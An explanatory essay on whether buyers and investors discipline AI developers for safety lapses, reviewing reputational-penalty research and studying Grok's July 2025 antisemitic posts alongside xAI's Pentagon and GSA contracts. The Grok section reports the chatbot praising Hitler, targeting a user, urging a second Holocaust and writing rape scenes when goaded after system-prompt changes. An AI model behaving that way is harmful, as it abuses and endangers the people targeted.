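# Business customers, investors and government buyers as a check on AI safety lapses

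## How an AI developer's safety record could reach its business customers

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day, depend on other organisations for much of their income and for the money to train the next model. Businesses pay to use the models in their own work or to build them into products. Cloud platforms, which rent out computing power, resell the models. Government agencies buy them on terms a central purchasing office has negotiated. Investors cover the developers' losses. Any of these partners could penalise a developer for a harmful or disgraceful model by taking its money elsewhere.

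A safety lapse occurs when a developer's model, or its handling of the model, causes or clearly risks harm that ordinary precautions would have prevented. Examples include a chatbot that publishes racist abuse after a careless update and a dangerous release made without the usual tests, even if nobody is harmed. A reputational penalty is the business a company loses because its partners trust it less. It excludes fines and damages, which courts and regulators set regardless of what customers think. Transmission occurs when a developer's bad safety record leads to lost sales, worse terms or more expensive capital.

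The 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill shows why fines and lost trust should be counted separately. BP paid $65 billion in clean-up costs and settlements, and its market value fell by $105 billion, according to *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025). Investors who expected bills that large had reason to sell even if no customer trusted BP less.

Advocates of safer AI care whether a developer's safety record reaches its business customers, because a developer that ignores newspapers and campaigners might still respond to a bank that is about to cancel its contract. Tomei and colleagues argue that purchasing standards, investors' checks, audits and insurance can all push developers towards caution, and that this pressure can be enforced without new laws because customers are already free to leave. As an example of an influential buyer, they cite the US military, whose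 purchasing rules shape what its suppliers build and whose annual budget they put at $916 billion. They do not claim that markets alone would protect the public.

### The companies

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a family of models and the chatbot that runs on them. The chatbot answers users publicly on X, the social network formerly called Twitter. xAI acquired X on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite-internet company, acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, according to *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026). An S-1 is the disclosure document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 came before SpaceX bought xAI, but Gizmodo's *'MechaHitler' Is SpaceX's Problem Now* pointed out that the chatbot's record is now a matter for SpaceX and its investors.

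Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it must weigh its stockholders' interests against those of the people it affects and against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, which had more than a billion weekly users by August 2026, according to the investment-research firm Sacra's *Anthropic* profile. Microsoft sells office software and runs the Azure cloud. Amazon owns Amazon Web Services, whose Bedrock service offers Claude to corporate customers. Google also runs a cloud and builds the Gemini models.

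### How developers sell their models

The most direct route is an application programming interface, or API, which lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive an answer. The developer charges by the token, a fragment of a word. Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet 5.5, for instance, costs $2 per million tokens sent and $10 per million received. Developers also sell subscriptions priced per user. xAI offers both. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of its filing, lists a Grok API, a Grok Business plan for small and medium teams and a Grok Enterprise plan for larger organisations.

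Usage-based pricing makes it unusually easy for customers to leave. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that enterprise customers paying by usage supplied about 80 per cent of Anthropic's $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026, and that many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic owes cloud providers hundreds of billions of dollars, much of it regardless of demand. It has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year deals with a fixed minimum spend, but those deals are still small compared with usage-based sales. According to Sacra, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come at the end of September 2026, less than it took in during the preceding three months.

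Many buyers never deal with the developer. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell both Claude and OpenAI's GPT models through their clouds, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*, and a company that already has an account with one of them can add a model without finding a new supplier. Amazon's and Google's platforms handled 47 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, up from 11 per cent in 2023, according to a confidential draft prospectus that Reuters obtained and 龙 summarised in Chinese in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) notes that both companies also own stakes in Anthropic. Amazon's was worth $74.2 billion on paper when Fortune (2026) described it in June. Either company would damage its own investment by dropping Claude. Consultancies are also intermediaries. PwC packages Claude into its work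 for clients, who may have had no say in the choice of developer.

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates purchasing terms for the rest of the US federal government. It keeps the Multiple Award Schedule, a standing list of commercial products that agencies can buy at pre-negotiated prices, according to Washington Technology's *GSA adds global AI providers to the schedule* (2025). GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to the Schedule in August 2025. Without it, an agency would ordinarily spend months negotiating its own terms, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Get Approval for Civilian Contracts* (2025). Agencies can also buy from resellers, firms that hold a government contract and supply other makers' products under it.

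Under OneGov agreements, GSA deals directly with a technology company, which offers its product to every agency at a discount. GSA says its AI agreements have widened access to AI tools for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. Under the xAI agreement of September 2025, GSA obtained Grok for $0.42 per agency for 18 months, with an option to upgrade to paid subscriptions aligned with the government's security standards. Security authorisation, a finding that a system may hold certain government data, is handled separately. Civilian agencies obtain it through a programme called FedRAMP, and the Pentagon grants it by Impact Level. If an agency had declined the offer, xAI would have lost 42 cents, plus whatever the agency might later have spent on the upgrade.

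### Penalties and their look-alikes

A developer may lose business after a safety lapse for unrelated reasons. The lapse caused the loss only if the buyer would have bought on the same terms had the lapse not happened.

Business customers often switch AI suppliers because of price or quality. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (June 2026) described corporate America as entering a phase of sticker shock over AI, which could reduce Anthropic's sales even without a safety lapse. Sacra observes that companies often hold accounts with both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as each new release changes which model is better at a task. Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. An analyst who saw only the invoices could mistake any of these changes for a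 loss of trust.

Regulators can also end sales by banning a product, but then the buyer does not make the decision. Gizmodo reports that SpaceX has disclosed investigations in the United States and abroad over allegations that people used its AI tools to make sexual deepfakes of minors. If an authority ordered the company to withdraw a product, the lost revenue would not be evidence that customers minded. A customer that left beforehand for fear of a ban would be a mixed case, because it would be choosing to leave in response to a legal threat.

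In a political quarrel, a government buyer leaves because it dislikes the supplier's stance. The Pentagon, for example, ended contracts with Anthropic in a dispute over limits on the use of Claude. Particle News reports that officials had flagged the company as a supply-chain risk. Political favour can also preserve a contract after a lapse that would otherwise have ended it.

### Five conditions for discipline by buyers

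The argument that buyers discipline developers needs all of the following to be true:

1. The buyer learns of the lapse.
2. The buyer minds it.
3. The buyer has an acceptable alternative.
4. The lost business is large enough for the developer to notice.
5. The developer responds by becoming safer.

All five conditions are hard to meet at once. If each had an independent 80% chance of holding, all five would hold in about one case in three.

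Buyers can easily learn of a lapse when a chatbot misbehaves on a social network, but it is hard when a developer quietly skips a test. A purchasing file that mentions the incident would be good evidence that a buyer knew, as would red-teaming (testing a model by trying to make it misbehave) that the buyer commissioned before signing. A contract signed without any questions about safety would suggest the buyer did not know. Tomei and colleagues regard the gap between what developers and buyers know as a central obstacle, and propose standard disclosures to close it. Their model does not settle whether this gap makes buyers more or less cautious. They write a buyer's aversion to risk as λ(I) = λ₀·e^(sI), where I is the gap in knowledge, λ₀ is the buyer's aversion when there is no gap, and s is the buyer's sensitivity to the gap. If s is positive, poorly informed buyers become too cautious,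 and if it is negative, they become too bold, which benefits a developer with something to hide.

How a buyer responds to a safety lapse depends heavily on whether the lapse harms the buyer itself (customer harm) or people outside the sale (third-party harm). Tomei and colleagues value an AI investment by the formula RAV = E(X) − λ·σ(X), where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is its standard deviation, and λ is the buyer's aversion to risk. Suppose a firm with a λ of 0.5 expects a model to save it $10 million a year, with a standard deviation of $4 million. The model is then worth $8 million to the firm. If the firm learned that the model leaks clients' data, the standard deviation might rise to $6 million, which would cut the model's value to $7 million. If it learned instead that the model had abused strangers online, both figures might stay the same, because the formula counts only the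 buyer's own return unless someone deliberately adds harm to outsiders. The buyer may still fear embarrassment, or its staff may object, but this would need separate evidence.

The example of Zoom, the video-call company, has the same limit. When its security came under scrutiny during the pandemic, Zoom hired outside auditors and introduced end-to-end encryption, but the people at risk were on Zoom's own calls. Good evidence that buyers care about harm to third parties would be a buyer that names a safety lapse as its reason for pausing, or that demands new safeguards in the contract. A buyer that knows about the lapse and renews on unchanged terms evidently does not mind enough to act.

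A buyer that cares about a safety lapse still needs a good enough alternative before it will switch. In the example above, the leak changes the purchase only if a rival's model is worth between $7 million and $8 million to the firm. If the rival's model were worth more, the firm would already have preferred it, and if it were worth less, the firm would stay. Many companies keep accounts with several developers, which suggests they can move work quickly, and cheap Chinese models that customers can run themselves widen the choice. But a buyer has no such alternative when one model is much the best for the job, or when every acceptable rival has a similar safety record. Quick switching can also make the penalty temporary, because customers who leave after a scandal can return when the developer releases its next good model.

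Developers vary widely in how much business they could lose before noticing. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so losing even one would noticeably reduce its revenue. xAI is less exposed because SpaceX has other income. SpaceX reports that its AI segment, which includes X as well as Grok, lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion, while its satellite-internet and related business made an operating profit of $4.4 billion. Anthropic has also agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029, according to Gizmodo. Those payments come to $15 billion a year, more than four times the AI segment's 2025 revenue, and do not depend on whether customers trust Grok.

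Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026) reports that SpaceX has told investors AI makes up 93 per cent of its potential market of $28.5 trillion, most of it enterprise applications. By that estimate, SpaceX could lose a great deal of future business if it puts off corporate buyers. A dated fall in sales or growth, or a large customer's exit that the developer acknowledges, would be evidence of a noticeable loss. A warning in a prospectus is much weaker evidence, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves in court, whether or not any customers have left. SpaceX, for example, warned that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode could bring lawsuits and an advertiser backlash.

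Losing business makes a developer safer only if improving safety is the cheapest way to win that business back. The developer could instead apologise and change nothing, hide the next lapse better, or look for buyers who care less. Precautions can also reduce sales. Sacra reports Anthropic's estimate that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. Strict enforcement would put that revenue at risk. Evidence that buyers made a developer safer would be a specific change after it lost business, such as a new test before release, a withdrawn feature, or fewer lapses of the same kind. If the change came first, or if a regulator was demanding it at the same time, there is little reason to credit buyers.

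Fear of losing customers may also lead a developer to take precautions before anything goes wrong. Such a developer will have few lapses and few cancelled contracts, and from outside its record will look the same as that of a developer whose customers never cared about safety. Lapses that buyers could see, at a time when they were free to leave, are much better evidence of how customers respond.

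## Which kinds of misconduct business partners punish

Economists were measuring how business partners respond to corporate misconduct long before companies sold AI models. They found that the response depends largely on whether the misconduct harms customers or third parties. In *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, Lott, Karpoff and Rankine (1999) illustrate third-party harm with an electroplating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. The fishermen downstream suffer, but they cannot punish the company by refusing to buy its plating because they never bought any. The company's customers could stop buying, but they have no direct reason to if the plating is as good as before.

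If this reasoning is right, trading partners will punish companies heavily for harming customers and hardly at all for harming third parties. Researchers have tested this idea on fraud, pollution and defence contracting. They usually count investors, employees and suppliers as trading partners along with customers, since all of them can demand better terms or stop dealing with the company.

### Fraud against customers and investors

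Most of these studies start from share prices. The researchers find the day the press first reported an allegation and calculate how much further the company's shares fell than expected given the wider market's movement. They then subtract fines, damages and other legal costs from the loss. The remainder is their estimate of the reputational penalty, meaning the lost sales and higher costs that shareholders now expect.

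Jonathan Karpoff and John Lott applied this method in 1993 to 132 cases of alleged or actual corporate fraud from 1978 to 1987. The companies lost an average of $60.8 million in market value, according to the University of Washington, where Karpoff taught. Legal costs made up only 5.5 per cent of that, or roughly $3 million, and the reputational penalty was about $57 million. After the energy company Enron collapsed, Karpoff used these results to argue against tighter accounting rules. He said Enron still had profitable operations, but electricity buyers and sellers no longer trusted it to honour its deals, and the legitimate business failed with the rest.

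Subtraction counts every loss that is not a legal cost as reputational. This overstates the damage to reputation when a company has published false accounts, because part of the fall in its shares merely corrects a price that was too high. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, separated this correction from the reputational loss. They attributed 8.8 per cent of the total loss to legal penalties and 66.6 per cent to reputation, which leaves about a quarter for the correction. The reputational loss was still more than seven and a half times as large as the legal penalties.

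British data allow a more direct comparison between harm to a company's trading partners and harm to the public. The Financial Services Authority, then the UK's financial regulator, and the London Stock Exchange announced cases only when they imposed a penalty, so investors learned of the misconduct and the fine together. Armour, Mayer and Polo, in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, found that the reputational loss was on average ten times the fine, but appeared only when the misconduct had directly hurt people who traded with the company. They note that earlier research, mostly American, also found only small and statistically insignificant losses when the victims were the public at large.

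### Pollution

Pollution is the standard case of third-party harm. Lott and colleagues collected 283 environmental cases against publicly traded companies from the index of *The Wall Street Journal* for 1980 to 1991. In one, a storage tank belonging to the energy company Kerr-McGee ruptured in 1986 and spread radioactive gas over part of eastern Oklahoma. The companies' shares fell by an average of 1.58 per cent when the first report contained an allegation, and by 1.92 per cent when it announced a charge or a lawsuit.

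The legal costs were large enough to explain those losses. The average fine or damage award was $9.43 million, and the average cost of cleaning up or complying with the law was $59.97 million. A few very large cases raised these averages, and the medians were $600,000 and $8 million. Lott and colleagues concluded that the law was disciplining polluters and that lost reputation added a negligible amount to their losses.

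Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, reached the same conclusion with a larger sample. It covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with documented fines for 148 of them, according to a summary by the asset manager Mirova. In the cases with penalty data, legal costs averaged 2.26 per cent of the company's market value, while its shares lost only 0.62 per cent, which left no loss to attribute to reputation. If cases that the press first reported at settlement are left out, reputation accounts for about 20.5 per cent of the loss, but that figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Share prices fell further when the eventual fine or damage award was larger. If customers were reacting to what the company had done, the fall should also have varied with the type of harm, but it did not.

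Mirova points out that the sample ends before social media and before most investors paid attention to environmental records, either of which could have made pollution more expensive for companies since. To check this, Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis on the original period and on more recent cases. The reputational penalty was statistically insignificant in both, and share prices fell less in the newer cases. An insignificant result does not prove that no customer left, and a reputational penalty equal to a fifth of the loss would matter to some companies. But a fifth is far below the 90 per cent or more that Karpoff and Lott found for fraud.

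### Fraud against the government

A defence contractor that cheats the Pentagon harms its own customer, which ought to bring a heavy penalty, but the penalty is heavy only for smaller contractors. Karpoff, Lee and Vendrzyk (1999), in *Defense procurement fraud, penalties, and contractor influence*, studied press reports of investigations, indictments and suspensions in military purchasing. Contractors outside the top 100 lost market value and then government revenue, and their losses were related to how much of their income came from government contracts. For contractors in the top 100, both changes were negligible. The gap in share-price losses remained after the researchers controlled for firm size, the type of fraud and whether the firm had offended before.

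Karpoff and colleagues describe the top contractors as influential, and political influence could explain their light treatment. So could a shortage of other companies able to build the same aircraft or submarine. In either case, harm to the customer was not enough to produce a penalty. Aftergood (2019), in *Defense Contracting Fraud*, reports Pentagon figures showing that from 2013 to 2017 the department signed more than 15 million contracts, worth over $334 billion, with contractors that had a fraud indictment, fine, conviction or settlement on their record. These figures show that a fraud case seldom shut a supplier out, but not that officials ignored the records, since a very large supplier may have settled one case about one small programme.

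Government buyers sometimes respond by changing the contract. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2019), in *Fraud Allegations and Government Contracting*, followed 296 whistleblower lawsuits, filed between 2000 and 2012, that accused companies of defrauding federal agencies. The agencies kept spending as much with the accused companies, but replaced about 14 per cent of their cost-plus contracts with fixed-price ones. A cost-plus contract covers the supplier's costs and adds a profit margin, which gives a dishonest supplier room to inflate those costs, whereas a fixed-price contract makes the supplier bear any overrun. Agencies cut their spending, by about 15 per cent, only after an investigation had ended in a settlement. Waiting was reasonable, because the government declines to prosecute most such cases.

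### Importers that cut off offending suppliers

The strongest evidence that buyers do punish third-party harm comes from international trade. *ESG Shocks in Global Supply Chains* (Bisetti, She and Žaldokas, 2023) matches US customs records of sea imports with RepRisk, a database of reported corporate incidents. It covers pollution, animal mistreatment, forced and child labour, dangerous workplaces and similar abuses at foreign suppliers between 2010 and 2018. Most of the victims had no part in the sale.

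Their sample contained 1,301 cases, each a trading relationship in a year when the supplier had an incident. For each case, they compared shipments in the three years before and the three years after. They then compared that change with changes over the same period in the same importers' trade with other suppliers, and in trade between companies with no incident. An importer whose whole business was shrinking would therefore not appear to be punishing a supplier. The number of containers from the offending supplier fell by 29.9 per cent relative to the comparison group, or by 31.8 per cent in the version published in *The Review of Financial Studies*.

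Many importers reduced their orders without ending the relationship, and these partial cuts made up about 44 per cent of all cuts. An incident made a relationship 4.3 percentage points more likely to end, or one and a half times as likely as usual. Where trade continued, shipments fell by 18.3 per cent.

Bisetti and colleagues trace much of this to the importers' own investors. After an incident at the same supplier, publicly listed importers cut their trade by 20 percentage points more than privately held ones. Cuts were also deeper at importers with more institutional shareholders concerned about environmental and social issues, and at importers that had recently received shareholder proposals on those issues. These differences make concern about product quality a less likely explanation, because it should have affected everyone buying from that supplier. Shoppers do not seem to have driven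 the cuts either. American retailers sold fewer of the affected importers' products, but prices rose, whereas a boycott would have lowered them.

So a supplier's harm to workers and neighbours gave the importers some reason of their own to act. Their shares fell by 0.1 per cent on average in the three days around a supplier's incident, and some of their shareholders were ready to complain. The people who were hurt could not cancel the supplier's orders, but the importer could, and its investors could press it to do so.

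Importers also cut trade more when the supplier was easier to replace, such as when it was small, its industry was competitive or other companies made similar goods. Bermejo, Ghofrani and Villegas-Sanchez found the same pattern in separate supply-chain data. Companies were more likely to drop a supplier after bad environmental or social news if its product was generic, and often kept it if the product was highly specific to their needs. In the importer data, cutting trade also hurt profits. Gross profit margins fell by 0.9 per cent at the importers that cut trade and did not change at the others.

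These results conflict less with the pollution studies than they first appear to. The pollution studies covered companies listed on American exchanges, while the trade data include many small private suppliers abroad, which are easier to replace. Share prices also reflect a company's whole business, so a supplier that replaced a lost American importer with a buyer elsewhere might have lost little value. Both sets of findings could be correct if buyers punish third-party harm when someone holds them responsible for it and they can easily replace the supplier.

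The suppliers that lost trade improved their environmental and social performance in later years, and those that lost more trade improved more. Suppliers that lost no trade showed no such improvement. Importers tended to return only to suppliers that had improved. The cuts may not have caused all of the improvement, because importers may have cut trade most with the suppliers that had the most to fix. Still, this is the best evidence from any industry that customers can make a supplier treat outsiders better by leaving.

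### The case for governing AI through markets

Tomei and colleagues want to build this kind of pressure into the AI industry through insurance, auditing, procurement and investors' due diligence. Insurance turns a remote risk into a yearly cost. When premiums rose for commercial buildings in disaster-prone areas, owners replaced roofs and made other improvements to get better rates. Cyber insurers already charge less to companies with good security. AI is harder to insure, partly because many industries rely on the same few models, so one fault could bring claims from all of them at once.

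Auditors would check what developers say about their own systems. Tomei and colleagues cite a catalogue of 43 questionable practices that AI researchers can use to make results look better than they are. Procurement standards would make certain tests a condition of sale. Their model is the US Food and Drug Administration, which clears a medical device more quickly if it is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. They concede that strict standards can shut out small firms that cannot afford to comply. Due diligence, the checks investors make before they commit money, would reward developers that could show they were careful.

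The proposals differ in how well they would protect outsiders. An insurer charges a developer for harm to outsiders only if the law would make the developer compensate them. A buyer can learn about a danger from an audit but may still have no reason to care. Investors who study a developer's legal exposure will count the lawsuits that outsiders can win and ignore the injuries for which nobody can sue. Tomei and colleagues cite BP after the Deepwater Horizon spill as a success for investor pressure, and the case fits the pollution studies well because the law made BP pay for the damage. Procurement is the most promising of the four here because a buyer can write protection for outsiders into a contract even if the law doesn't require it, but this works only if the buyer wants to protect them.

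They acknowledge that their formula for the value of an AI investment, RAV = E(X) − λ·σ(X), has the same gap, because E(X) counts only the buyer's own return. They warn that σ(X), the spread of possible returns, may also fail to capture fines, lawsuits and ethical breaches. They expect λ, the buyer's aversion to risk, to be low while enthusiasm for AI is high, so buyers are likely to be least careful during a boom.

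### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company has a 1 per cent chance of losing $20 million through a fault in the AI model it uses. After a safety lapse at the developer, it raises its estimate to 3 per cent. Its expected loss rises from $0.2 million to $0.6 million, an increase of $0.4 million. A rival's model would bring the risk back to 1 per cent, but switching would cost $1 million, so a company that looked only at expected returns, with a λ of zero, would stay.

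A more cautious company might leave. For a loss of size L with probability p, the standard deviation is L·√(p(1 − p)), which rises here from $1.99 million to $3.41 million. If λ is 0.5, the company treats the extra $1.42 million as equivalent to a loss of $0.71 million. Adding the $0.4 million in expected losses brings the total to $1.11 million, just enough to justify switching. That holds only if everything else about the investment is certain. If the return already had an unrelated standard deviation of $4 million, the lapse would cost the same company about $0.8 million in all, and it would stay.

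Now suppose the $20 million loss would fall on strangers. Neither E(X) nor σ(X) changes for the buyer, so it would stay even if switching cost one dollar. A conscientious buyer might count the strangers' expected loss as its own, but that is again $0.4 million, still less than the cost of switching. Leaving might not help the strangers anyway, because if the developer keeps running the same model for other customers, the strangers face much the same danger unless losing the buyer's business makes the developer more careful.

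The risk of public embarrassment can change whether a buyer stays or leaves. A buyer might lose $30 million in business if the press or investors linked it to the model. If the lapse creates a 5 per cent chance of that happening, the expected cost is $1.5 million and the buyer leaves. At a 2 per cent chance, the expected cost is $0.6 million and it stays. A company that uses the model to sort invoices, where nobody outside can see it, might put the chance close to zero.

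Developers can also keep customers by promising to cover their losses. Tomei and colleagues note that AI suppliers have offered unlimited indemnities of this kind to keep up their sales. An indemnity that covered the full $20 million would remove the buyer's reason to leave in the first version of the example. The developer would still pay for its lapses, but through claims instead of lost sales. Strangers would gain nothing from the promise unless it covered them too.

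### What this predicts for AI developers

A developer that leaks its customers' confidential files is likely to lose sales. Those customers must answer to their own clients, who may sue, and they have good reason to expect another leak if they stay. A developer is also likely to lose sales if its model deletes a customer's database or puts invented figures into the customer's accounts. These failures are the AI equivalents of fraud and faulty goods, for which reputational penalties have been heaviest.

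Hateful posts by a chatbot on a social network should lose the developer much less business. The people they insult are mostly not the developer's business customers, and a firm that uses the same model to write software can expect the quality of its software to stay the same. But Lott and colleagues mention an argument that evidence of pollution or falsified documents could make customers doubt the quality of a company's products. Similarly, a bank that planned to let its account holders use the model might reasonably conclude that it would insult them too. Buyers with public-facing products should therefore react more strongly than buyers that use the model internally. Listed companies should react more strongly than private ones, if AI buyers behave like the importers.

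Catastrophic risk, such as the chance that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, should lose a developer the least business. A buyer might well be among the victims, but buying from a rival would barely reduce that danger, so the risk gives it little reason to switch. Until a catastrophe happens, the buyer also has no incident to be embarrassed by. A developer that skipped a test for dangerous capabilities could therefore expect to keep its customers, unless they took the omission as a sign that it was careless about things that affected them.

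The response should depend on how easily customers can replace the supplier, as well as on the lapse. If the defence studies are a guide, a government will be lenient with a developer it finds hard to replace, and may ask for different terms while spending as much as before. Companies that already hold accounts with several developers are more like the importers of generic goods, and can cut back easily. Many would probably send fewer requests to one model and more to another without cancelling a contract or announcing anything, so only the developer would see the change.

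## Grok's antisemitic posts and the federal contracts of 2025

A buyer can punish a supplier by taking its product off the list of things the buyer's staff may order. How much the supplier loses depends on how long the exclusion lasts and what it would have sold in that time. When Grok began praising Hitler in July 2025, two federal buyers were already dealing with xAI. The Pentagon announced a contract with the company six days later. At the General Services Administration (GSA), Grok disappeared from the Multiple Award Schedule for some weeks, returned at the end of August, and by late September was available to every federal agency for 42 cents.

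### The posts and xAI's explanation

On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had significantly improved Grok. By the following Tuesday the chatbot was calling itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game character, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). It accused a woman in a screenshot of celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods, tagged an account with the surname Steinberg, and mocked the name. The account seems to have had nothing to do with the woman, and the video she appeared in was probably at least four years old. When a user asked which twentieth-century figure could best deal with the problem, meaning Jewish people, Grok chose Hitler. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust, and other users got it to write violent rape scenes.

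Over the preceding weekend xAI had changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions for how the chatbot responds to users. xAI added a line instructing Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated, and another instructing it to assume that media viewpoints were biased. Musk had recently accused Grok of parroting "legacy media" after it responded that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadlier than left-wing violence since 2016. xAI deleted the line about political incorrectness on the Tuesday.

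The company gave a different explanation late that Friday, in a statement reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI said an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had restored obsolete instructions to the code that governed how Grok interpreted users' posts. It ran ablations, removing parts of the system to find which caused the fault, and blamed three of the old instructions: to be unafraid of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply as a human would and be engaging. xAI said these instructions made Grok amplify whatever it found in a thread, including hate speech.

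xAI said that old code had slipped back in by accident, a problem a supplier can fix. But the line NPR reported was new, and it matched Musk's complaints about the chatbot's answers. A prospective customer who believed the latter explanation would have to expect more surprises whenever the answers annoyed him. This was also the second such episode in two months. In May, Grok had engaged in Holocaust denial and kept raising false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, which xAI attributed to an unauthorised change to the system prompt.

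The posts were a safety lapse because ordinary precautions would probably have prevented them. The danger had been known since 2016, when Twitter users baited Microsoft's chatbot Tay into praising Hitler within a day of its release. xAI found the cause afterwards by experimenting with Grok's instructions, and could have tested them on hostile posts beforehand. It was also slow to switch the chatbot off. By its own account, its staff noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, and the update stayed live until about 3 p.m., 16 hours in total. Grok kept posting for about three hours, perhaps longer, after xAI knew.

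### The Pentagon's award

On Monday 14 July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which an AI system carries out a multi-step task instead of just answering a question. Each contract was worth up to $200 million, according to CDAO (2025).

A ceiling is the most the government can pay under a contract, and the government may pay far less. If the Pentagon had ordered $2 million of work from xAI and then lost interest, the contract would still have been worth "up to $200 million". Critics and journalists often dropped the "up to", which made the award look like a guaranteed payment. CDAO announced the four ceilings without saying how much it had committed to any of the companies, and it did not specify which missions the work would support, as Albon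 (2025) pointed out in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. The Pentagon has not made it easy to find out how much xAI actually received. The Intercept had to sue for records of the military's dealings with the four companies, which Biddle (2026) described more than a year later in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

Officials had probably chosen xAI before the posts. DefenseScoop reported that OpenAI had received the first contract under the same effort in mid-June, a prototype agreement that was also for $200 million, with work due to finish in July 2026. DefenseScoop also reported that an official said more partnerships were on the way the day after the Pentagon announced the agreement. xAI joined the pool late. *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk’s “Grok”* (2025), from Senator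 Elizabeth Warren's office, quotes a former Pentagon contracting official as saying that xAI's contract "came out of nowhere" when other companies had been under consideration for months. NBC News had reported that nobody considered xAI for such a contract before March 2025, a finding that Warren cited in her letter to the department and that her office repeated in *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags*. In March, Musk was still working for the White House, where he led the drive to cut federal spending.

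So the award to xAI is poor evidence of what the Pentagon would have done if it had been choosing suppliers the week after the posts, but it does show that the posts were not enough to make the department wait. The Pentagon had already announced OpenAI's contract separately, and it could easily have named Anthropic and Google on 14 July and delayed xAI's award for a month while someone investigated. Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*, noted that the two-year-old company had most recently been in the news because its chatbot praised Hitler.

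Studies of defence fraud found that the Pentagon is lenient with influential contractors, and Warren suspected the same here. But Musk's influence was at a low point in July, after he and President Trump had fallen out in public and Trump had threatened to cancel government contracts with Musk's companies. A simpler explanation is that the department saw no connection between insults on a social network and the military work it had in mind. The pollution studies suggest that buyers would treat harm to third parties this way.

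### Grok leaves GSA's list and returns

GSA was further along with xAI than its public statements suggested. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* cites a source who said that GSA employees met xAI representatives, without Musk, on 4 June. In August, WIRED reported, based on internal documents and unnamed employees, that GSA leaders had left a meeting enamoured of the chatbot. Futurism's *Dampened Enthusiasm*, which retold WIRED's account, says that subordinates kept asking the leaders whether they were sure, and that the leaders insisted they had to have Grok.

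Agencies were to buy Grok through Carahsoft, a large reseller of government technology. On Carahsoft's website, FedScoop found a service agreement for xAI's products in a file that included the words "GSA Approved 6.26.25". The agreement appeared to be adapted for a government customer, with the indemnification clause left blank, for instance. GSA therefore seems to have approved xAI's terms of sale twelve days before the posts.

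GSA had not finished testing Grok. In the week of the posts, its coders were discussing Grok 3 on a public page of GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. On Tuesday 8 July, one of them was still struggling to get access to the model, according to FedScoop's *Grok for gov?*. Two people said that GSA had recently approved Grok for GSAi, its internal tool for using several companies' models. If they were right, the approval may well have come before the coders could test it. The GitHub page went offline after the story appeared.

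The following Monday, 14 July, xAI launched a set of products called Grok for Government and announced that every federal department, agency or office could now buy its products through GSA, according to FedScoop's *Elon Musk’s Grok is now working with the US government*. This timing is consistent with Futurism's summary of the WIRED report, according to which GSA leaders initially remained enthusiastic after the posts.

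xAI's technology disappeared from Carahsoft's federal listing at some point in the next month. An archived copy of the page showed it among the company's federal offerings through GSA, but by mid-August the live page offered it only to state and local governments. GSA added the rival products Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to the Schedule on 5 August. A week later it announced that agencies in all three branches of government could have Claude for $1 each (GSA, 2025). OpenAI had a similar deal. When GSA opened USAi, a platform on which agencies can evaluate AI models, Grok was not on it.

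WIRED then reported that xAI had been in line for an agreement like its rivals' but lost it. Two of WIRED's sources believed the posts were the reason. GSA would not confirm this. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency was treating all companies equally, and that a model's absence "should not be interpreted as exclusion or a final determination".

Two weeks later WIRED published internal emails. In one, Josh Gruenbaum, who runs GSA's purchasing arm, told staff that Grok "needs to go back on the schedule ASAP per the WH" (the White House), as quoted in Engadget's *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved*. He wanted all the xAI products GSA had listed before, versions 3 and 4, and asked for someone to contact Carahsoft immediately. By 29 August both versions were for sale on GSA Advantage, the government's online marketplace.

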